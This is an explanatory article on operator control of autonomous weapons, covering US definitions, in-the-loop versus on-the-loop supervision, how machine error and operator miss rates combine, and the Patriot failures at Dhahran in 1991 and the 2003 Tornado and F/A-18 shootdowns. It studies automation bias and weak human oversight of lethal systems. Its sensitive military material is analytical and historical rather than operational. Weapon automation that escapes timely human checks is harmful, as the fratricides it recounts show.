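# Human-machine teaming and operator control in autonomous weapon systems

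## What it means for a person to control an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Close-in naval guns such as the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, which date from the 1970s, search for, track and fire at incoming objects that fit a preset profile of speed and approach angle. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that they do this without any artificial intelligence (AI). Newer examples include loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, and drones that carry image-recognition software. In all of these cases, somebody decides where and when the weapon may fight, and somebody may watch it while it does. The results therefore depend on both the people and the machine, and engineers who study the two together call them a human-machine team.

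### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which specialists usually cite as Directive 3000.09. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system is the one given above. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator is the person who runs or supervises the weapon during use. The directive does not define "commander", but it distinguishes people who authorise or direct the use of a weapon from people who operate it. The commander is the person who decides whether, where, when and under what limits the weapon is used. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the 2023 directive within 90 days.

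The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into an enemy radar that matches its settings. Suppose a successor also had a camera and a radio link to an operator on the ground. It would be working as a semi-autonomous weapon if the operator picked out a particular radar for it to attack, and as an autonomous one if the operator launched it into a valley to attack any radar of a certain model. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group but a model of tank does not, and the same reasoning applies to radars.

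The distinction is less clear than it seems because people also program the munition's target settings, as Schraagen points out, so a human choice lies behind both attacks. In the valley, however, the person chooses a whole class of objects across an area, which increases the risk of false matches and harm to bystanders. The person using the weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews in its account of the treaty talks in Geneva.

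Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the American wording the "standard view" because the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars use something similar. They also find it too broad, since read literally it covers landmines (which the directive excludes in a separate clause) and even combat dogs. Narrower definitions have other problems. Britain's Ministry of Defence used to reserve "autonomous" for systems capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. In 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed on a definition of lethal systems that is close to the American one and adds loss of life as a result of the attack. The broad wording is more useful for studying control, because operators of an old naval gun and a new drone face much the same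 problem of when to step in.

### What the commander controls and what the operator controls

Most of the commander's control comes before launch. Suppose the commander restricts the munition to attacking one model of air defence radar, within a box ten kilometres by ten, during the two hours after 14:00. The rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force, also forbid attacks near a hospital in the north of the box. Each of these limits prevents mistakes that an operator might not catch later. If the box contains no civilian airfield, the munition cannot hit an airfield's radar there, however poor its software is. A two-hour window leaves less time than an eight-hour one for a column of refugees to stop beside the target. The weakness of this kind of control is that the information behind it may be out of date by the time of the attack. An order given at 14:00 may rest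 on what scouts saw at noon, and the attack may come at 15:50.

AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but people would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". That intent is mostly up to the commander, and limits on target, place and time are how it is put into the machine.

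During the flight, the operator controls whatever those limits left open. Two arrangements are common. With a person *in the loop*, the munition finds a radar, sends a picture and circles until the operator authorises the attack. With a person *on the loop*, it sends the same picture but attacks unless the operator stops it. Engineers also call the second arrangement supervisory control: the human sets the goals, monitors the system and intervenes when something looks abnormal. An on-the-loop munition is still an autonomous weapon, because an operator who can override it has not selected the target. The original Harpy concept needs neither arrangement, and the operator of a munition without a radio link has no control after launch.

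If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop will not attack, but one with a human on the loop can. The US military has begun to consider moving from the first arrangement to the second. In June 2026, Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* described a revised targeting manual, in which the military expects to move from systems where a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the manual is about the future and the official was describing the present. But "critical operational decisions" could mean the approval of every attack or only the approval of the mission.

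An operator needs more than an abort button to control a weapon. A NATO working group, cited in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, listed five things a person needs: freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour and the effects of the environment. Our munition might begin its dive three kilometres from the radar at 100 metres a second, which gives the operator 30 seconds. If the picture takes five seconds to arrive and the abort command takes five to return, the operator has 20 seconds to notice a parked ambulance, work out that it matters and press the button. The operator can change the outcome but has little time to do so. Diplomats in Geneva argue over rival standards of human control, but any standard has to take this time limit into account.

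### Why accuracy is not enough

A manufacturer might advertise that the munition's software classifies 95 per cent of objects correctly. A commander cannot work out from that figure how many attacks will go wrong. Suppose the test range held 100 enemy radars and 100 other objects that resemble them. The software flagged 95 of the radars and 5 of the other objects, so 5 per cent of its proposed attacks were mistaken. Now suppose the valley holds 20 enemy radars and 180 lookalikes. The same software flags 19 radars and 9 lookalikes, and about a third of its proposed attacks are mistaken. Nothing in the machine has changed. (All the numbers in this example and the ones below are invented.)

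The operator then stands between a mistaken proposal and an attack. For each attack that the machine proposes, or will carry out unless someone stops it:

**chance of a wrongful engagement = chance the machine is wrong × chance the operator fails to stop it, given that it is wrong**

The table applies this to 1,000 proposals from two versions of the munition. The older version is wrong in 5 per cent of proposals and the newer version in 2 per cent. The last column shows how many correct proposals the operator vetoes. Each of these vetoes leaves an enemy radar working.

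| Machine and operator | Mistaken proposals | Share of mistakes the operator misses | Wrongful engagements | Correct proposals vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older machine, watchful operator | 50 | 20% | 10 | 38 (4%) |
| Newer machine, inattentive operator | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 (1%) |
| Newer machine, watchful operator | 20 | 20% | 4 | 39 (4%) |
| Newer machine, over-cautious operator | 20 | 5% | 1 | 294 (30%) |

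The newer machine makes less than half as many mistakes as the older one. With an inattentive operator, it destroys 970 radars instead of 912 but still produces ten wrongful engagements, the same number as before. Had the operator missed 60 per cent of the mistakes, there would have been twelve wrongful engagements, more than with the older machine. Halving a machine's mistakes reduces wrongful engagements only if the operator's miss rate less than doubles.

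The over-cautious operator prevents three more wrongful engagements than the watchful one but leaves 255 more enemy radars in action, or 85 for each mistake avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the radars do next. If they guide missiles against crewed aircraft, the vetoes may also lead to deaths. A wrong veto is a more serious problem in air defence, where it lets an incoming missile through. The Patriot air defence system has an automatic mode for situations in which people may be too slow. The Department of Defense recognises this trade-off by defining the minimising of failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, which a weapon that never fires does not do.

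The formula gives only the rate of wrongful engagements per proposal. At the same rate, a munition that makes three times as many proposals causes three times as many wrongful engagements. The formula also counts a mistaken attack on an abandoned truck the same as one on a school bus. Its main use is to show that measuring the machine alone is not enough to judge the weapon.

Research on teams also supports measuring the person and the machine together. A National Academies committee wrote that a team's performance is not the sum of its members' individual performances, and it doubted the common assumption that a person and an AI system together will outperform either alone. It judged that they will do so only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. These conditions are expert opinion,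 not the result of one decisive experiment. The committee also records an objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who thinks that calling a machine a teammate misleads its users and prefers terms such as "supertool". His objection has some merit for a munition that explodes on arrival. The committee replied that the word does not imply equal authority or responsibility, and the case for measuring the pair together does not depend on which term is used.

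### Why operators miss mistakes

Much of the operator's miss rate comes from the job rather than the person. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they do not practise, and an unusual event like a failure calls for more skill than normal running. If the designers installed the computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the operator can hardly check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs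 intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

The munition closely fits Bainbridge's description. Its software handles the clear cases, such as a known radar transmitting in the open, while the operator has to judge the doubtful ones at short notice, after an hour in which nothing happened. Bainbridge gave no figures for weapons, and the size of the effect will vary from one weapon to another.

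An operator's control can fail through poor situation awareness, automation bias or loss of vigilance. *Situation awareness* is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator who sees only a small picture of a radar mast may be fully alert and still not know that a field hospital moved in next to it that morning. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An operator may have the right information on the screen and still defer to the label "radar, 97 per cent". *Loss of vigilance* is the decline in attention during a long watch for something rare. Better displays may improve situation awareness, but they will do little to help an operator who has stopped paying attention.

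This is also why the two terms in the formula tend to move in opposite directions when the software improves. An operator who reviews 20 proposals a day from a machine that is wrong 5 per cent of the time meets one mistake a day on average. If the machine is wrong 0.2 per cent of the time, the operator meets one every 25 days. Mistakes become unfamiliar, and each correct proposal gives the operator more reason to expect the next to be correct. Airports counter a similar problem by inserting false images of weapons into baggage scans so that screeners keep finding something. An army could likewise insert wrong proposals in training, and the gain from a better machine depends on such work.

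### What changes when the surroundings change

Battlefields change in ways that test ranges do not. Objects appear that were not in the software's data, such as a radar on an unfamiliar truck. Enemy crews adapt by switching off their radars when they hear a drone, setting out decoy transmitters, and parking the real radar beside a building they expect the attacker to spare. Civilians move, so a road that was empty at noon is full at three. Jamming can block the radio link or the satellite signals the munition uses to navigate. The Department of Defense lists jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, along with coding errors and faulty interaction between people and machines.

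Software is *brittle* if it works well in expected conditions but fails in ones its designers did not foresee. Schraagen describes the problem as a gap between demonstrations and real use, since engineers can make almost anything work if they idealise the conditions enough. He also draws on Jon Lindsay's argument that AI depends on plentiful data and stable collective judgments, which war tends to destroy. The argument is a sound warning against assuming that a system will perform as well in combat as it did in tests, but it goes too far as a general verdict on military AI. Schraagen himself mentions reports of Ukrainian drones that attack in autonomous mode.

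A single change in conditions often makes both the machine and the operator perform worse. Suppose the newer munition is wrong in 2 per cent of its proposals on the range, and its operator misses 20 per cent of those mistakes. That gives 4 wrongful engagements per 1,000 proposals. In battle, decoys raise the machine's error rate to 8 per cent, while a poor picture and a crowded screen raise the operator's miss rate to 60 per cent, giving 48 wrongful engagements per 1,000. The machine's error rate rose fourfold and the operator's miss rate threefold, so wrongful engagements rose twelvefold. Testers could miss this if they examined the machine and the operator separately, each under its own mild stress.

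Jamming also changes the effects of having an operator in the loop or on it. Suppose the newer munition and its watchful operator lose their link for 30 per cent of proposals, right and wrong alike. With the operator in the loop, those attacks do not happen. Wrongful engagements fall from 4 to about 3 in 1,000 proposals, but the number of correct attacks lost rises from 39 to about 321. With the operator on the loop, those attacks go ahead unchecked. Only about 27 correct attacks are lost, but wrongful engagements rise to about 9. An army under heavy jamming therefore has a strong military reason to prefer the on-the-loop setting just when the operator is least able to supervise. It could also program the munition to break off whenever the link fails, which amounts to putting the operator back in the loop and accepting the loss of correct attacks.

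### Why complex software is hard to predict

Commanders and operators can plan around a weapon's limits if they know them. Complex software makes those limits harder to find, even for the people who wrote it.

One reason is that modes interact. The directive calls a system's status at a given moment its "operating state". Suppose the munition has four phases of flight (transit, search, attack and abort), two loop settings, three conditions of the radio link (good, weak and lost) and three ways of navigating. That makes 72 combinations and 5,112 possible changes between them. If the engineers add a function for sharing targets with other munitions, and it has three settings, there are 216 combinations and 46,440 possible changes. Most of these changes are harmless and many cannot occur, but somebody has to establish which. Even if each function has passed its own test, a fault may occur only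 in an unusual combination of circumstances, for example when the link drops after the operator has pressed abort but before the munition has left its attack phase. The operator also has to remember which combination the munition is in and what it will do next.

Learned components add a different kind of uncertainty because, unlike ordinary software, they have no written rules that a programmer can read. To make a component that recognizes radars, for example, a computer adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until its answers match a set of examples. Testers can show the component pictures and count its errors, but they cannot show it every picture. It may have come to rely on something incidental, such as the snow in most of the training photographs, and nobody would notice until it was used where there was no snow. Most such components stay fixed after training. Lundgren and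 Wood argue that systems that keep learning during use almost certainly could not pass the testing required before an army may field a weapon, because the system would keep changing.

Engineers update even fixed software. An update may be urgent, as when the enemy introduces a new decoy, but a change that helps the munition reject the decoy may also make it worse at recognising a real radar in the rain. Engineers guard against this with regression testing, repeating earlier tests to check that the update hasn't broken anything. US policy requires new testing after changes, and AI tools that write code are likely to increase the number of changes to test. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires Pentagon developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to review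 and approve any such change to a safety-critical function.

Code review checks the munition's software but not the operator's understanding of it. An operator who has spent six months learning when to distrust the munition has learned how one version of its software behaves. After an update, some of that knowledge is out of date, and the operator may not be able to tell which part.

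## The Patriot air defence system in 1991 and 2003

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the first Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The strike killed 28 Americans and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. An American Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Both failures involved software operating in conditions its designers had not planned for.

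Patriot is a mobile system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In 1991 each battery had one radar, a control station for its operators and eight launchers. A battalion headquarters usually coordinated six batteries.

### The clock error at Dhahran

*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office (GAO) audit for Congress, traced the miss to the way Patriot's computer kept time. When the radar detected something that moved like a Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next. The radar then processed only the echoes from the range gate, a limited region around that point. The system treated an object inside the gate as a Scud and kept tracking it. If the gate was in the wrong place, the system discarded the real missile's echo.

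The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started, so after an hour it held the whole number 36,000. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by one tenth. But one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. Its binary digits run 0.000110011001100 and so on without end. The computer's registers, the small stores in which it did arithmetic, held only 24 digits, and it dropped the rest. Each tick therefore came out about 0.000000095 seconds too short, according to George Mason University's *Some disasters caused by numerical errors*. With ten ticks a second and 3,600 seconds an hour, the error after 100 hours was:

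**0.000000095 × 10 × 3,600 × 100 ≈ 0.34 seconds**

GAO's auditors calculated how far the range gate would move as the error grew.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. The difference doesn't affect the explanation, because Patriot lost its target after running for about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

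The slow clock would have had little effect if the computer had converted every time in the same way. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs the interval between two detections, and if both times are wrong by the same amount, the error disappears in the subtraction. Even after 100 hours, the interval between two detections a second apart would have been wrong by only about a millionth of a second. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains that the errors did not cancel because the programmers had inserted a more accurate conversion routine in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a poorly converted time from a well converted one, which left the whole 0.34-second error in the result. Using the less accurate routine throughout would have produced a smaller error. Regression testing would have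 caught the fault only if somebody had left the system running for many hours, because after one hour the gate was off by just seven metres.

The designers had little reason to run such a test. They had built Patriot to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. Batteries were supposed to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, they stayed in fixed positions to protect bases and cities, and their targets flew more than twice as fast.

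### What the users knew

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army office in Alabama that managed Patriot's software received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after the system had run for eight hours. Its officials knew that Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. The shift grew in proportion to time, so it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours (8 × 50 ÷ 20). According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to work this out. They thought that the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a stretch.

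They corrected the software and released a new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way, but they did not specify how long a run was too long. A crew could have removed the error by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. This was an easy and effective form of control, but operators needed to know after how long a run to use it. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army documents quoted in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) give 24 February as the date it arrived in Saudi Arabia. Both dates may be right, as the tape still had to travel from its point of arrival to the battery.

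GAO blamed the delay on wartime transport, but installing each new version also required shutting the system down for at least one to two hours, and the Army changed the software six times during the conflict. Worry about shutdowns also helps to explain why the warning came from Israel. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders refused to attach portable recorders in case they stopped the system unexpectedly, whereas Israeli commanders used them.

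It is uncertain how many lives a correct clock would have saved. GAO established that the clock error prevented the battery from tracking the Scud, but not that a Patriot would otherwise have destroyed it. Skeel notes serious doubts about how well Patriots could hit Scuds.

### Automatic fire and where it came from

The fullest account of Patriot's automation comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with the operator on the loop. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless someone stops it, so it counts as an autonomous weapon system. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight.

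An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that Patriot's logic for automatic fire was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once a person authorised Safeguard to begin, its computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a weapon meant to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a commander would tolerate great risk. Patriot works much lower down, in air that may be full of friendly aircraft, where there are many more chances to mistake one object for another.

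Hawley worked on studies of Patriot before the Army first fielded it in 1984. The studies supported the view that the automatic mode was too brittle for use against aircraft, and the original guidance was not to use it. Hawley was most troubled that the mode was nearly all or nothing. It had few "decision leverage points", or points where an operator can influence an engagement without taking it over completely from the computer. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's distinction between sharing and trading control. An operator and a computer share control when they handle different parts of the job at the same time, and trade control when one hands the job to the other, as when a Patriot operator switches to automatic mode.

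Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Scuds in 1991 because a ballistic missile arrives too fast, and the steps of intercepting it are too complex, for people to take part in each one. The Army was pleased with the result. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none had led to a loss. In his view, the apparent success made the Army complacent, and it came to rely too much on automatic mode.

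### The loss of the Tornado

By 2003 the coalition had up to 40 American and 22 allied Patriot fire units in the region. They were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Coalition aircraft flew more than 1,000 sorties a day overhead. Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, described the crowded skies in his last e-mail home, and UPI (2003) reports that avoiding American Patriots was one of his top concerns.

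The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the first aircraft was lost. Late on 22 March, a Tornado with a crew of two was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait as the second aircraft of a pair. Before the engines started, ground crew had tested its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, a radio device that replies to a coded signal from a radar. On the way back, the crew checked that the IFF switches were in the right positions. The pilot began to descend towards the airfield.

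A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A descending Tornado met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The system sent an IFF interrogation and received no reply. The crew followed the rules of engagement for self-defence and launched an interceptor, which hit the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

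Several protections had failed before the Patriot crew made its decision. The Tornado's IFF probably had a power fault, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The airmen could have followed a procedure for returning without IFF, but only if they knew that theirs was not working. A simpler unencrypted code, which all coalition aircraft used, might have identified the Tornado, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery had to speak to battalion headquarters through a neighbouring unit's radio. This left the crew without a wider picture of the air traffic, and may also be why the battery lacked the codes. The planners of the Tornado's route home had not taken account of where the Patriots were.

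The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were also very broad. The programmers had based them on the many types available around the world, rather than on those Iraq was likely to have. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter. The software could classify the Tornado as a missile without malfunctioning. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, uses the accident to argue that reliability and safety differ, since parts that work as designed can be dangerous in combination. The distinction is useful here, although the IFF probably did fail.

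A person was involved in the launch. The Ministry of Defence reports that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had waited. But their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had learned to recognise generic threats and had little practice at spotting false alarms. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time available at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters because a crew with only ten seconds could do little except accept or reject what the screen showed, while a minute would have let them at least try to ask headquarters about the track.

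### The order to bring launchers to ready

In the days that followed, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted him, assumed that the radar was Iraqi, and mistakenly fired a missile at a Patriot battery. Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with a Patriot unit, described crews seeing false missile tracks on their screens and wondering whether they were real, according to an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

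After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so Patriot units began keeping their launchers in standby, which prevented them from firing. The control stations stayed in automatic mode, however, so the system could fire as soon as a launcher returned to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant White was flying an F/A-18 over Iraq. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* places the shootdown near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad. In Hawley's reconstruction, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. The first launcher to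 become ready engaged the track. It fired a PAC-3, a newer type of interceptor that switches on its own radar seeker near the end of its flight. The seeker found White's aircraft instead of a missile, and the interceptor destroyed it.

The tactical director gave an order about the condition of a machine, and the machine's settings turned it into an order to fire. He could have made this mistake even with a perfect understanding of the tactical situation, because he lacked knowledge of the mode. Standby, which was meant to give people more control, created a new combination of settings that was dangerous to leave.

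A news report on the investigation, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, gives a different account. It quotes US Central Command's summary as saying that staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile" after two batteries reported an incoming missile, which suggests that headquarters did intend to fire. Hawley, who had studied the incident for the Army, describes the settings in more detail, but the public summary does not confirm what he says about the director's intention. The reports from two batteries would have looked like independent confirmation, but they were much weaker evidence if the same interference had affected both radars.

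The sources also disagree about the error itself. According to the Central Command summary, the batteries misidentified White's aircraft, and Hawley's earlier papers also describe an F/A-18 that the system misclassified. In 2017, however, he described a false track with no aircraft behind it, and doubted that the crew knew what they had hit. If the 2017 account is right, better software for telling aircraft from missiles would not have been enough. The system also needed to recognise false tracks, and somebody needed the time and information to stop the interceptor.

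Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was. A Central Command spokeswoman later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

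The Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, responded by barring them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from the war, since there is often no time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile. No more missiles came. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

### Two mistakes among 41,000 sorties

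Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's whole performance in the 2003 war and judged its missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The panel counted eight of these engagements as successes, with supporting data from other sensors, and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or coalition deaths. They were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, but they had short ranges, and the crews had large areas to defend. The crews also held their fire when they should have. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that they let six other Iraqi missiles go because of where they were going to land.

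The same 30 days involved about 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile engaged. If each sortie counts as one opportunity to shoot down a friendly aircraft, Patriot avoided the mistake almost every time:

**2 ÷ 41,000 = 0.005 per cent, or one sortie in 20,500**

Yet the share of engagements that were mistaken was high:

**2 ÷ (9 + 2) = 18 per cent**

Both figures are correct. The first is low because there were many friendly aircraft, and the second is high because there were few enemy missiles. The same effect appears in the example of the munition that searched a valley with few radars and many lookalikes. The first row of the table shows the real case from 2003. The other rows are hypothetical and keep the same error rate per sortie but change the surroundings.

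| Situation | Friendly sorties | Enemy missiles engaged | Mistaken engagements expected | Share of engagements mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| No enemy missiles | 41,000 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Heavy missile attack | 41,000 | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Heavy missile attack, few friendly flights | 4,100 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

An army that tested Patriot in the last of these situations could correctly report that 99.9 per cent of its engagements were right, yet almost one in five would be wrong when it used the system in Iraq. Because there were only nine enemy missiles to engage in Iraq, reducing the mistaken share to 1 per cent would have required no more than one mistake in about 450,000 sorties, an error rate 22 times lower than Patriot's actual rate.

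Two incidents are too few to give a precise rate. They would be reasonably consistent with an average of anywhere from about a quarter of an incident to seven incidents if the same war were repeated many times. The calculation also fits the F/A-18 case only roughly, because on Hawley's account the mistake began with interference and not with the aircraft. Heavy traffic still increased the risk, because an interceptor fired at a false track is more likely to encounter an aircraft in a crowded sky. The panel noted that with 60 fire units and 41,000 flights, there were potentially millions of occasions on which a Patriot could observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to occur.

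The panel found three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the members were puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. The links between Patriot and other air defence systems, including radar aircraft and Navy ships, were too weak to give everyone a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. The panel thought this design was suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft. It called for more operator involvement and the changes to software, displays and training needed to allow it.

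More operator involvement would have helped only if the operators had information beyond what the computer gave them. A person decided to launch at the Tornado, but had almost no evidence except the computer's label. A working IFF or a link to headquarters might have given that person a reason to disagree with the label.

### Training, vigilance and the warning of 1992

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and autumn reading the investigations, interviewing people and watching crews train.

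They traced the problem to decisions made years before the war. As in Bainbridge's industrial plants, the designers had left operators the tasks the system could not handle, without establishing what those tasks were or whether a person could do them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it was tracking, but the developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The testers assumed that operators would make up for the machine's errors but never checked whether they could.

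After the first Gulf War, the Army also used less experienced crews and trained them less. An Army board of inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills". Such drills can teach a crew to set up a battery or complete a launch sequence quickly, but they are less useful when the sequence is running correctly against the wrong target. Hawley argues that drills make operators brittle in the same way as software. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control.

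Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, count a decision to fire as "positive human control" only if it comes from conscious problem-solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation. By this stricter standard, an operator who approves every target has little control, even though the system cannot fire without him. The definition describes what went wrong in the Tornado shootdown better than the distinction between being in the loop and on the loop. However, it is harder to enforce, because checking whether an operator thought before pressing a button is much more difficult than checking whether the system requires him to press it.

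Hawley had given a similar warning in 1992. While working on another air defence project, he read the research on people and automation and concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using the automatic mode as it had against the Scuds. He argued this with the people who developed the system and its training, failed to persuade them, and set out his reasons in an unpublished paper. After the shootdowns, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

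This account is Hawley's own, and the 2005 edition of the paper appeared after the events and refers to them, so we cannot tell from it exactly what he had predicted. He accepts that his field is much better at predicting what kinds of error will occur than how many or when. Still, the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board each found that operators had learned to trust the system too readily. Hawley also criticises his own profession. For some 20 years, he writes, the specialists responsible for adapting Patriot to the soldiers who operated it had concentrated on matters such as controls, displays and symbols, and had overlooked the operators' loss of effective control and growing need for expertise.

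### What the Army changed

The Army began to teach crews that the system could be wrong, adding incidents like those of 2003 to their training and showing them how to question the computer's classification of a track. It also tested a new battalion-level coordination centre, similar in concept to the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers, where crews use automatic fire under different procedures. The aim was to move the decision to fire from two people in a van to a larger team with more information.

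Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new control called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of leaving launchers in standby and requires an operator to consent explicitly to an engagement. Had it existed in April 2003, an order to bring the launchers to ready would not have been enough to fire at the false track. An operator would also have had to consent, though a crew that believed a missile was coming might well have done so.

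In 2006 the Army tested software that was supposed to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. Hawley, one of the evaluators, found that simulated fratricides, and conditions likely to cause them, were still far too common. A test can include harder situations than a typical day of war, so the results do not give a rate for combat, but they show that the new software and training had not removed the problem. The Army's evaluators concluded that the system now demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. According to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly omitted these difficulties. The Pentagon's director of operational testing reached the same conclusion about training after a later test.

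Training and careers changed most slowly. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School demonstrated a course built on repeated practice with difficult cases, and it did well. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the teaching method, which his team considered more important, made little progress. Becoming competent at managing an air battle takes several years of full-time work, but the Army kept moving people to other posts. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training times had not increased substantially and that crews still did not stay in their jobs long enough to become proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

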